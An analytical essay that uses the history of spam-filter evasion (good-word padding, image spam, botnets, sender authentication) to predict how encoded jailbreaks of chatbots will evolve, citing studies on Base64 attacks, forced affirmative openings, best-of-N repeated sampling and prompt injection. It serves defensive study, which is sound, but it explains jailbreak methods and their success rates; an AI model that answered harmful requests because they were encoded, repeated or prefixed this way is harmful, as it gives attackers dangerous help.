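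In the general theory, the filter's payoff also includes a cost for every feature it measures. Dalvi and colleagues could not test this on spam, because checking whether a word is present takes almost no computing. The cost became important when reading a message meant running OCR or a hidden Markov model. A recipient could read a picture or a split-up word at a glance and had only one person's mail to read, while a mail service had to process everybody's mail, most of it spam, with little computing available for each message. ASCII art, image spam and the more elaborate misspellings exploited this difference.

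### Good words

Adding innocent words exploited a different weakness, since the filter could read every word and still misclassify the message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add, without assuming that the spammer knew the filter's probabilities. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail's volunteers had labelled before May 2004. The maximum entropy filter adjusts the weights of all the words together to fit the labels. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10 percent, partly because some of the labels were wrong.

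A spammer who could not test messages against the filter had to guess which words to add to get past it. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

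A spammer with an account on the service could find good words by experiment. Starting from a legitimate message, the spammer changes one word at a time to make it more like spam, until the filter blocks it. The blocked version is only just over the threshold, because the version one word earlier got through. The spammer then adds dictionary words to the blocked version, one at a time, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. A longer procedure ranks these words by strength.

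The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on unaltered mail, missing 31 percent fewer spam messages. But it gave some words very large weights, which made it easier to fool once a spammer had found those words.

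Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's case for personal filters. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, presented efficient algorithms for learning enough about this kind of filter to attack it.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining, which Wittel and Wu had not tested on padded messages. Before retraining, the filters let through between 63 and 99.9 percent of the spam they had been blocking when spammers added word lists found by experiment. After training on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before it. Lowd and Meek described these experiments as preliminary. Retraining can keep up only if the mail service finds new words faster than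 the spammers do.

### Why image spam collapsed

Image spam peaked in early 2007 and then fell quickly. Marshal, another email security company, measured it at 40 percent of spam in the first quarter and 15.6 percent in the week ending 20 May, according to *The end of image spam* (Salek, 2007). Other companies reported different levels and timing. Computerworld New Zealand's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam* gives a January peak of 52 percent from Symantec, while Secure Computing still counted 38 percent at the beginning of July. IBM found almost none in the second quarter of 2008, according to ITBusiness.ca (2008). IBM's security researchers later recorded brief returns to about 13 percent in October 2008 and April 2009, and another wave in December 2013.

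Filter companies tended to credit better filters for the decline in image spam. This is plausible, since SpamAssassin caught most image spam even without reading it, and filters could detect the disguises themselves. Marshal's product director called better filters only a possible reason and noted that the total amount of spam had not fallen. If filters caused the decline, spammers responded by changing how they advertised rather than stopping.

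Law enforcement may also have helped. Many of the images promoted cheap stocks, which the people behind the spam planned to sell once the price rose. On 8 March 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in 35 companies whose stocks spammers had promoted (Thomsen, *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*, 2007). Consumerist's *SEC Cracking Down On Stock Spam* (2007) quotes a Symantec report that credited the suspensions with reducing this kind of spam by making it less profitable.

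Security companies disagreed, however, about whether stock spam had fallen. Prince (2007), in *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, reports that Marshal measured a drop from 50 percent of spam in February to 5 percent in June, while Sophos measured a steady 25 percent. Sophos's Graham Cluley called the suspensions "a minor inconvenience" because spammers could promote other stocks.

Stock spam had not ended. On 7 August 2007, messages with PDF attachments reached nearly 30 percent of all spam, mostly because of a campaign for a single stock, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *PDF spam levels plummet*. Soon afterwards, PDF spam was below 1 percent. A Sophos analyst suggested that opening an attachment was too much trouble for recipients. The suspensions may explain part of the fall in stock spam, but they do not explain why spammers selling other things stopped using images.

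Message size probably contributed to the decline of image spam. IBM found that the average spam message grew from 6 kilobytes to more than 10 between 2005 and 2006, as image and HTML spam spread, and had shrunk to less than 4 by 2008. A spammer with a fixed amount of bandwidth could send at least two and a half times as many messages at the smaller size. Once filters caught most image spam, spammers gained very little from using the extra bandwidth.

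Spammers also used a simpler method, sending little more than a web link. Such messages rose from 60 percent of spam in early 2007 to about 90 percent in the second quarter of 2008, according to ITBusiness.ca's report of IBM's figures. Some linked to advertisements on free photo-sharing sites, which filters could not simply block because people also used them for personal photos. A filter would have had to fetch the linked page to find out what the message was selling, while the recipient only had to click.

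## 2008–2026: How the spam contest settled

A message that contained little except a link gave a filter few words to analyze. But a computer still had to send it, and the link had to lead to a shop that could take payment. Defenders increasingly focused on the computers, domain names and bank accounts that spammers used. These cost money and can take time to replace, whereas rewording a message costs almost nothing.

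### Blacklists and hijacked computers

A computer that connects to a mail server reveals its IP address, the number that tells the server where to send its replies. The server can look this number up in a blacklist, a shared list of addresses that have recently sent spam, and refuse the message without reading it. Mail services also record how much good and bad mail has come from each IP address, and this record is called the sender's reputation.

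Spammers responded by changing addresses. In the mid-2000s most blacklists changed only once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it appeared on a list. Others rented botnets, which are networks of infected computers, mostly in people's homes, that criminals control remotely. One operator charged $3 a month per computer. Blacklists also caused false positives, because an honest sender could inherit a listed address or share one with a spammer.

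*Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, studied a large botnet called Storm from the inside in spring 2008. The researchers ran eight infected machines that relayed Storm's orders to the computers sending its spam, so they could read the orders and the delivery reports. They also monitored a blacklist that held about 46 million addresses at any time. Of the 40,864 computers that reported deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the blacklist at some point, about three-quarters of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. The other listed computers typically appeared within an hour and a half.

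Once a computer was on the blacklist, most mail services accepted less of its spam, though some seemed to ignore the list. Blacklisting could therefore make a single computer much less useful to the Storm botnet, but the botnet had many others.

Defenders also tried to stop spam where it was sent. Some internet providers blocked port 25, which mail servers use to receive email from one another, so that infected home computers could not deliver messages directly. At least one group of spammers got around this by sending data through an unblocked machine while giving a blocked machine's address as the source. Replies went to the blocked machine, and the mail appeared to come from it.

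Web mail companies could make sending harder for their own users, for example by requiring them to solve a puzzle that was hard for a program. Researchers at Microsoft considered such measures surprisingly successful on services like Hotmail. These measures were easier to introduce there than across all email because one company controlled every account. AI companies likewise control the accounts of the customers they check.

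Spammers kept using web mail, however. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, lists web mail accounts, botnets and hijacked blocks of IP addresses among the methods spammers adopted as blacklists improved.

### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues also measured what the spam earned. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages so that recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy took no payment details, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

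Over 26 days, Storm's computers received instructions to send this advertisement to 347,590,389 addresses. About 10,500 visitors came to the site, not counting automated programs, and 28 of them tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages.

For each million messages, the spammer's profit is

(revenue × spammer's share) − cost of sending.

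If the spammer and the pharmacy split the revenue evenly, a million messages earned the spammer $3.93. Hiring somebody to send them cost almost $80, so the campaign would have lost about $76 per million. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were sending their own advertisements and had only to maintain the botnet. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of the network, and that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns.

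The calculation helps explain why better filters did not make spammers stop. If a filter blocks half of the messages that used to get through, the spammer's revenue halves but the cost of sending stays the same. This could ruin a spammer who pays $80 per million messages, but a botnet's owner can make up the loss by sending twice as many.

### Domain names and banks

Spammers also needed working links. Filters could check the domains in links against blacklists of domains that spammers had used, without fetching the pages. Spammers registered cheap domains to discard once they were blacklisted, or sent readers through free hosting sites and hacked websites. The Rustock botnet sent out millions of links to meaningless domains, apparently to fill the blacklists with useless entries.

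Levchenko and colleagues looked for something harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. The card payments showed which banks collected the money.

| What the seller needed | Largest suppliers in 2010 | Cost or difficulty of replacing it |
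|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the sites' servers | From about $30 a month, with thousands of companies to choose from |
| Domain name | One registrar handled almost 40% | Often less than $1 when bought in bulk |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled more than 95% | At least five days, plus fees and money held back as security |

The figure for banks assumes that all shops in one sales programme used the same bank. The test orders supported this, with only two exceptions.

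Few banks would knowingly handle payments for goods advertised by spam, and sellers needed a bank connected to Visa or Mastercard to reach most Western customers. Many sellers changed banks during the next four months, but Levchenko and colleagues found only one bank they had not seen before. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could keep the list of banks current with a few test purchases, which would take less time than a seller needs to open a new account. They did not test this proposal, and they expected political opposition to it.

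Spammers earned little, but spam was still a large problem for everyone else. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is about 100 to 1, and it would be higher if the costs included other countries. The costs would also have been much higher if companies had not already been spending money on filters.

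### Proving which domain sent a message

An IP address is a poor guide to who sent a message if the sender can rent thousands of them. A domain name is more useful because a legitimate business usually keeps the same one for years. But email was designed without any check on the name in the "From" line, so anyone could write a bank's address there. Three standards now address this problem, using records that a domain's owner publishes in the internet's public directory of names:

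- SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the sending computer is among them.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server checks the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner ask for messages that fail to be rejected or sent to the spam folder.

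Suppose a fraudster who owns `pills.example` sends a message with `billing@bank.example` in the "From" line. SPF checks a separate return address that recipients rarely see, so the fraudster can put `pills.example` there and pass. The message still fails DMARC, because `pills.example` does not match `bank.example`.

Spammers can pass all three checks by using domains of their own. When Microsoft introduced Sender ID, a standard similar to SPF, in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether that domain is trustworthy. It does stop spammers from borrowing somebody else's reputation, and a new domain has no good record of its own.

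### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

These checks were of limited use while many legitimate senders ignored them, because rejecting all unauthenticated mail would have blocked too much good mail. Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), written by a Gmail product manager, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 percent. It also announces stricter rules for 2024 for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo supported the change.

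Bulk senders must now use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google also tells them, in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. If they exceed these limits, more of their mail may go to spam folders, though they are not automatically banned. Above 0.3 percent, Google will not help with delivery problems. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that does not comply.

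Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 percent, according to Google figures that tech360.tv reported that October. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives the same numbers. The figures show that senders adopted authentication, but they don't measure how much spam the rules stopped, since spammers may have sent some of the same messages with valid signatures.

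A spammer can still authenticate a domain, or divide a mailing among many domains so that each stays below the threshold. Dividing the mailing is expensive for advertising that hardly anyone answers. At Storm's rate of one sale per 12.4 million messages, a mailing sent to Gmail in a single day would need about 2,500 domains for each sale. Even at $1 per domain, that is roughly 25 times the value of an average Storm order. Reusing the domains on later days would reduce the cost, but only until their reputations fell.

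### RETVec and altered letters

Filters continued to read the text of messages. Look-alike letters, invisible characters and added keywords were still common enough in 2023 that Google (2023) cited them as reasons for changing how Gmail's spam classifier processed text.

A classifier has to turn words into numbers before it can learn from them. Many systems first split each word into fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so changing one letter can produce a very different set of fragments. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe the replacement that Google developed:

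1. Take up to 16 characters of a word and write the code number of each as 24 binary digits. This gives 16 × 24 = 384 ones and zeros, and works for any alphabet.
2. Pass them through a small neural network, which reduces them to 256 numbers.
3. Give those numbers to the spam classifier in place of the word.

The researchers trained the small network on words from 157 languages, adding random typos to up to a quarter of their characters. The network learned to give similar numbers to different versions of the same word. "V1agra" should therefore get numbers close to those for "Viagra", so the classifier can recognise it without having seen that spelling before. Unlike Lee and Ng's program, RETVec has no slow decoding step. The two spellings still don't get exactly the same numbers, so the classifier may also be able to treat the disguise as evidence of spam.

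Google reports that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection by 38 percent, reduced false positives by 19.4 percent, and cut the classifier's use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, by 83 percent. Much of the drop in TPU use came from the smaller classifier that RETVec made possible.

Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38 percent means the new classifier caught 38 percent of the spam the old one would have missed, not that Gmail caught 38 percent more spam. With the false positive rate held at 0.80 percent, this raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points. The old classifier must therefore have missed about 1.34 percent of spam (0.51 ÷ 0.38), and the new one about 0.83 percent. This is a substantial improvement for a service that receives billions of spam messages, but little spam was getting past the old classifier.

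Classifiers using RETVec were trained to tolerate random errors but remained vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. Bursztein and colleagues tested RETVec on news articles with three programs that look for character changes that will fool a classifier. The attacks succeeded 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a classifier using SentencePiece, the method that RETVec replaced in Gmail. The rates may differ for Gmail, which detects spam rather than sorting news by topic and has other evidence besides the wording.

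### Hidden text and QR codes

Other disguises exploit differences between what a filter processes and what a recipient sees. In an HTML message, a sender can make text invisible by setting its size to zero or giving it the same colour as the background. Hidden text can break up suspicious words, as HTML comments did twenty years earlier, or add innocent ones, as lists of good words did. A filter cannot block all hidden text, because legitimate newsletters use it to set the preview line in the inbox.

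Fraudsters also put links in QR codes, the square patterns that a phone's camera can read. A filter can decode an image of a QR code more easily than it can read distorted image spam, because the code has to be clear enough for any phone. A sender can avoid using an image by drawing the squares with block-shaped text characters, much as spammers drew "Xanax" with letters in 2005. The filter must then turn the text into a picture before it can decode the link. This takes more computing, but the disguise also works against the sender, because the recipient has to scan the code with a phone.

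### The terms of the settlement

The contest over spam continues but has become stable. Spammers still send enormous amounts of mail, and large providers have to keep spending money to stop nearly all of it. Much of the remaining harm comes from fraud aimed at particular people or companies rather than from mass advertising.

Spam rose from about 10 percent of email in 1998 to as much as 80 percent by around 2007. About ten years later, a Google manager put it at 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail received, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. Google's more recent figures, which are totals rather than shares, show no sign that spammers are giving up. Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* puts spam at nearly 10 million messages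 a minute, or about 14.4 billion a day.

Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If that is right and Gmail blocks 15 billion messages a day, at most about 15 million get through, an average of one every five or six months for each of its 2.5 billion users. The true number may be higher, because Google cannot count spam that its filters miss and nobody reports. The claimed miss rate of less than 0.1 percent is much lower than the 0.83 percent for the text classifier with RETVec. The two figures come from different measurements, but the gap is what one would expect if evidence about senders caught much of the spam that the text classifier missed.

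Keeping the rate this low has required repeated investment. In 2024, a year after it announced RETVec, Google added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that the model blocked 20 percent more spam and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Filters still depend on those reports, as they did in 2003, but people no longer do most of the reviewing. Users also reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of that year's holiday season than a year earlier.

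The change in the kind of harm is harder to measure. In 2010, Levchenko and colleagues studied mass advertising for pills, watches and software, while Google's announcements since 2023 have mainly covered phishing, malware and scams. Google may emphasise these threats because they worry its users most. But the defences also favour fraud that needs few messages. Someone who poses as a supplier and asks ten employees to pay an invoice stays far below the 5,000-message threshold, and can make much more from one success than Storm made from a sale. If the request comes from the supplier's own hacked account, it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC and benefits from the supplier's good reputation. The fraudster need not disguise any words, because a request to pay an invoice looks like ordinary business mail.

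## Six predictions from the spam record, and where the comparison may fail

The history of spam suggests six predictions about encoded jailbreaks. The first four concern disguised text, and the last two concern the contest between attackers and defenders as a whole. Each comes with an example of a result that would count against it.

1. A defence trained on plain text fails on disguised text that its reader can still read. Graham's filter treated a new misspelling as fairly innocent, however obvious the word was to a person. The equivalent for chatbots would be a model that refuses a request in English but gives a useful answer to the same request in a code. The prediction fails if models refuse about as often in the codes they can read as they do in English.
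2. A disguise with a recognisable format dies out soon after defenders detect it, and using it becomes evidence of abuse. Spammers stopped writing letters as numeric codes soon after filters began to detect them. Standard codes such as Base64 should therefore be among the first to stop working on chatbots, and guards should start to treat them as suspicious. The part about suspicion is less certain, because programmers have good reasons to use Base64, while almost nobody had an honest reason to write an "e" as a number. A well-known code that still worked on new models years after its publication would count against the prediction.
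3. Listing variants fails, while recovering what the reader sees works, at a price in computation. Nobody could list a million spellings of "Viagra", and the program that recovered disguised words was too slow for a large mail service. Guards trained on known codes should miss new ones, and guards that decode text first should catch more but cost more to run. A cheap guard that caught new codes without decoding them would be evidence against this. Google's RETVec came close to doing that for altered letters.
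4. Disguise costs the attacker legibility. Spammers gave up fonts that defeated OCR, apparently because customers could hardly read them either. In a chatbot, the cost would be a jailbreak tax, meaning that the jailbreak itself makes the model's answers worse. Researchers can measure it by asking harmless questions both in plain text and in code. If the answers are equally good, the prediction is wrong.
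5. Defence moves from the message to the sender. Mail services came to rely heavily on blacklists, domain checks and senders' reputations. AI companies should likewise pay more attention to who holds an account and what else that person has asked. The prediction fails if checks on single requests continue to do nearly all the work.
6. The contest ends in a small, steady leak that defenders hold down by continual spending. Gmail stops almost all spam, but spammers still send billions of messages a day. Either a permanent fix that needed no further work or a success rate that stayed high despite years of spending would count against this prediction.

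The last two predictions would have been hard to make early in the contest over spam. In 2002 Graham called the message the spammers' Achilles heel, because they could get around any other barrier. He also expected good enough filters to make spam unprofitable, so that spammers would stop sending it. The contest over chatbots is now about as old as the contest over spam was in 2002.

Tests of the first prediction also depend on how researchers count successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three small open models. When they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. When another model graded how specific and convincing the replies were, the success rate was 2.7 percent. One of the models, Vicuna,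 had often just translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker. The grader can make mistakes too.

### A reader that can also refuse

Unlike an early spam filter, a chatbot's model can often read disguised text itself. If it gives a relevant answer to a question in Base64, it has in some sense decoded the question, so it already has the information it needs to refuse, without a separate decoding step. This is a reason to expect the first prediction to fail eventually, and to doubt that the extra computation in the third is always necessary.

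*ARMOR* (2025) offers some evidence that training can help. It describes a model trained to work out what the user really wants before it answers. The researchers retrained the model without any examples of three types of jailbreak, including coded language and unusual formats. The three types had made up 20.7 percent of its training examples of jailbreak strategies. On them, the retrained model was still safer than two other safety-trained models. But it had seen other jailbreak strategies in training, so the result does not show that refusals learned from plain text alone would carry over to codes.

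People are also no better at reading distorted text than they were in 2003, so the range of disguises that spammers can use has hardly changed. But models improve, and a cipher that one model garbles may be easy for its successor. Attackers would then have another usable disguise, with a lower jailbreak tax. The fourth prediction could therefore hold for each new model but matter less over time.

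Greater ability might also help defenders, but making models larger seems to be an inefficient way to do this. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports tests of models trained for particular tasks. On a task involving spam, attackers' success rate fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent as the models became roughly 1,000 times larger. On some other tasks, size made little difference.

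### When one answer is enough

Advertising by spam requires volume, but someone misusing a chatbot may need only one good answer.

Suppose a spam filter misses 1 message in 1,000. A user who receives 50 spam messages a day will see one every 20 days, which is a minor annoyance. Now suppose a chatbot's defences miss 1 harmful request in 1,000, and an attacker tries 1,000 times. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one works is

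1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

To keep this attacker's chance below 1 percent, the defences could miss only about 1 request in 100,000.

Nguyen and colleagues show that repeating a harmful request can work even without disguising it. They sent 50 harmful requests in plain English to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, at an ordinary setting for randomness. They measured success in two ways, by checking whether a reply avoided stock refusal phrases and by using a stricter grader. When they sent each request once, none succeeded by either measure. When they sent each request 100 times, all 50 succeeded at least once by the first measure and 25 did by the second. Some of those 25 may be errors, since grading 100 replies per request gives the grader more chances to be wrong.

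The 63 percent is too high if the tries share a common obstacle. A model may refuse one request almost every time and another only usually, and repeating the first is mostly wasted effort. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for this. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance that all *N* tries fail is then

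Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is 1, this simplifies to β ÷ (β + *N*). With β at 999, the average chance of success on one try is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 999 ÷ 1,999, or about 50 percent.

The table also applies the formula to a wider spread and adds the two extreme cases. The average chance of success on a single try is 1 in 1,000 in every row.

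| Variation between requests | Chance per try for the median request | Average chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Moderate (α = 1, β = 999) | about 7 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Wide (α = 0.1, β = 99.9) | about 6 in a million | 21% |
| 1 request in 1,000 always works, the rest never do | 0 | 0.1% |

A single-try success rate is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

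Real models show this variation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, success rose much more slowly for most models, because a few requests hardly ever worked. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers got through on every request within the number of tries allowed, so no very hard requests held the average down.

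Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average curve as a power law, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that it is a clean one. The curve's exact shape affects forecasts for attackers who make many more attempts than anyone has tested.

The 63 percent figure can also be too low. An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing what the defence blocks, so later tries may have a better chance than earlier ones. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers can drop the hard requests and concentrate on the easy ones.

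Defenders can limit the number of tries. If a company closes an account after ten blocked requests, each account has about a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the attacker needs 100 accounts to make 1,000 tries. This assumes the company notices the failed attempts and can stop the attacker from easily opening new accounts. If it can do both, rare misses support the fifth prediction.

A company also has to consider the risk across all its users. If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), which can be large even when every *p*ᵢ is tiny. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies test models on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. The researchers developed a way to estimate the risk from the most dangerous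 requests in a large set by testing a small one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Those forecasts assumed that attackers do not adapt.

However, one harmful answer does not always lead to harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Someone attempting this would probably need help many times, which gives a company more chances to notice. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages also needs a large number of them, much as a spammer does. The comparison with spam is weakest when a single answer gives someone the only help they still need.

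### Reports, feedback and open models

Mail users report spam, but people who jailbreak a chatbot have no reason to report their success. AI companies therefore have to look for failures themselves, by monitoring use or attacking their own models, and may never learn about some failures. Disguises could last longer than the second prediction suggests, at least if attackers keep them secret.

Attackers, however, get better feedback than spammers did. In an essay republished by 150sec, Gautham Koorma argues that feedback let spammers experiment instead of guess. Spammers put a tiny invisible image in each message and learned that the message had been opened when the recipient's mail program fetched the image. In response, mail programs stopped loading remote images automatically. Developers cannot hide a chatbot's decisions in this way, because the user sees at once whether it has answered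 or refused.

Some models also have no company checking their use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that attackers can then retrain the model or remove parts of it, and need not care if this damages its other abilities. Attackers who can remove the refusals this way have little need for a cipher. The fifth and sixth predictions therefore apply only to models that companies host. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes hosted models as much harder to break than they used to be, though not impossible.

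Open models also reduce what attackers gain by jailbreaking hosted ones. An attacker who can get the same help from an open model has little reason to spend hours disguising a request to a company's chatbot. Encoded jailbreaks therefore matter most for help that only hosted models can provide.

### Other comparisons with computer security

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) are among several researchers who have used older security problems to predict what will happen with AI. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, they compare safety training to security features added to the internet after its basic design was complete. Developers add safety training after a model has learned most of its abilities, so it cannot cover every input the model can process. They also argue that defenders cannot stay ahead while new attacks are much easier to produce than new defences. They predict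 that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs, preferably ones with mathematical guarantees.

Email supports only part of this argument. Its security features also came late and left gaps, but mail services now block all but a small amount of spam without having replaced the original design. One reason is that a spammer needs many successes, so how well chatbot defences work may depend more on how many answers an attacker needs than on when developers added the defences.

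Work on prompt injection gives one reason not to rely on older comparisons. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns security professionals not to treat it like SQL injection, in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. David C explains that programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a complete fix for prompt injection may be impossible.

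Spam filtering never had a complete fix either, so this objection does not weaken the comparison. Some of David C's advice matches the predictions. He warns that lists of forbidden phrases will fail because attackers can reword them endlessly, and he advises organisations to watch for failed attempts because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack.

AI companies also expect the contest to continue. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" OpenAI expects to keep strengthening its defences and uses automated attacks to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own systems, recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. These statements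 agree with the sixth prediction, but they are forecasts by companies that would be held responsible for any failure, and they are not evidence that the leak will be small.

Prompt injection resembles spam more than jailbreaking does in one respect, because the user is the victim and has a reason to report it. It may also be changing as email fraud did, which came to rely on ordinary-looking requests with no disguised words. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating someone through a plausible story.

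Narayanan and Kapoor use email to argue for defences outside the model. A phishing message can be an ordinary email with a malicious link, so nothing in a request to write the email shows that it is for phishing. They recommend relying on email scanners and lists of dangerous links instead. They also argue that it is easier to judge an account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request alone, which is the reasoning behind the fifth prediction. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to ruling out safety measures in the model itself. Mail services still combine methods, checking the text of messages as well as the sender.

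Rando and colleagues think language models present a harder problem than spam filters did. It was clear whether a spam message had reached the inbox, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and even people who read an answer may disagree about whether it is harmful. The researchers also argue that an attacker can divide a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, in reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easy to prevent because some answers are unacceptable in any context. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say there has been little progress against the strongest attacks.

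Average results can look good partly because many tests use attacks that do not adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, using human attackers and automated methods. It argues that researchers had neglected a lesson from a decade of work on fooling image classifiers, where defences regularly fell to variants of known attacks. A test that uses only published codes can show that old codes have stopped working, in line with the second prediction, but not how well a defence would cope with an attacker who invents a new one.

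## 2023–2024: Refusals that did not carry over to encoded requests

The first prediction, that a defence trained on plain text fails on disguised text, had an early test in the spring of 2023. People were already sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT online, only a few months after its release. That July, Wei and colleagues released a paper proposing two reasons why these jailbreaks worked.

### Two ways for refusal to fail

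Mismatched generalization, which let Claude answer the Base64-encoded question about a stop sign, comes from a difference in training data. A large model learns Base64 during pretraining, the first and broadest stage. Safety training uses far fewer examples, probably almost all of them in ordinary language. The model can therefore learn to follow Base64 requests without training on any examples of refusing them.

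Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives work without disguising the harmful request. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt can tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary writing, so once the model has written it, an answer is more likely to come next than a refusal. GPT-4 answered 22 percent of harmful requests under an attack of this kind, but only 6 percent when the required opening was "Hello!"

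Only mismatched generalization resembles a spam filter missing a disguised word. Many published jailbreaks exploit both causes, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the encoding.

### GPT-4, Claude and Base64

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 30 methods, including plain requests as a control, on 32 harmful requests taken from the companies' own safety tests. They then tried three of the most effective methods on another 317 requests written by GPT-4, chosen because both GPT-4 and Claude refused them in plain English. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear.

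The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request with nothing added | 16% | 3% |
| Base64 request, with an instruction to respond to it | 9% | 0% |
| Plain request, reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Three combinations of Base64 with other attacks | 56–94% | 66–84% |

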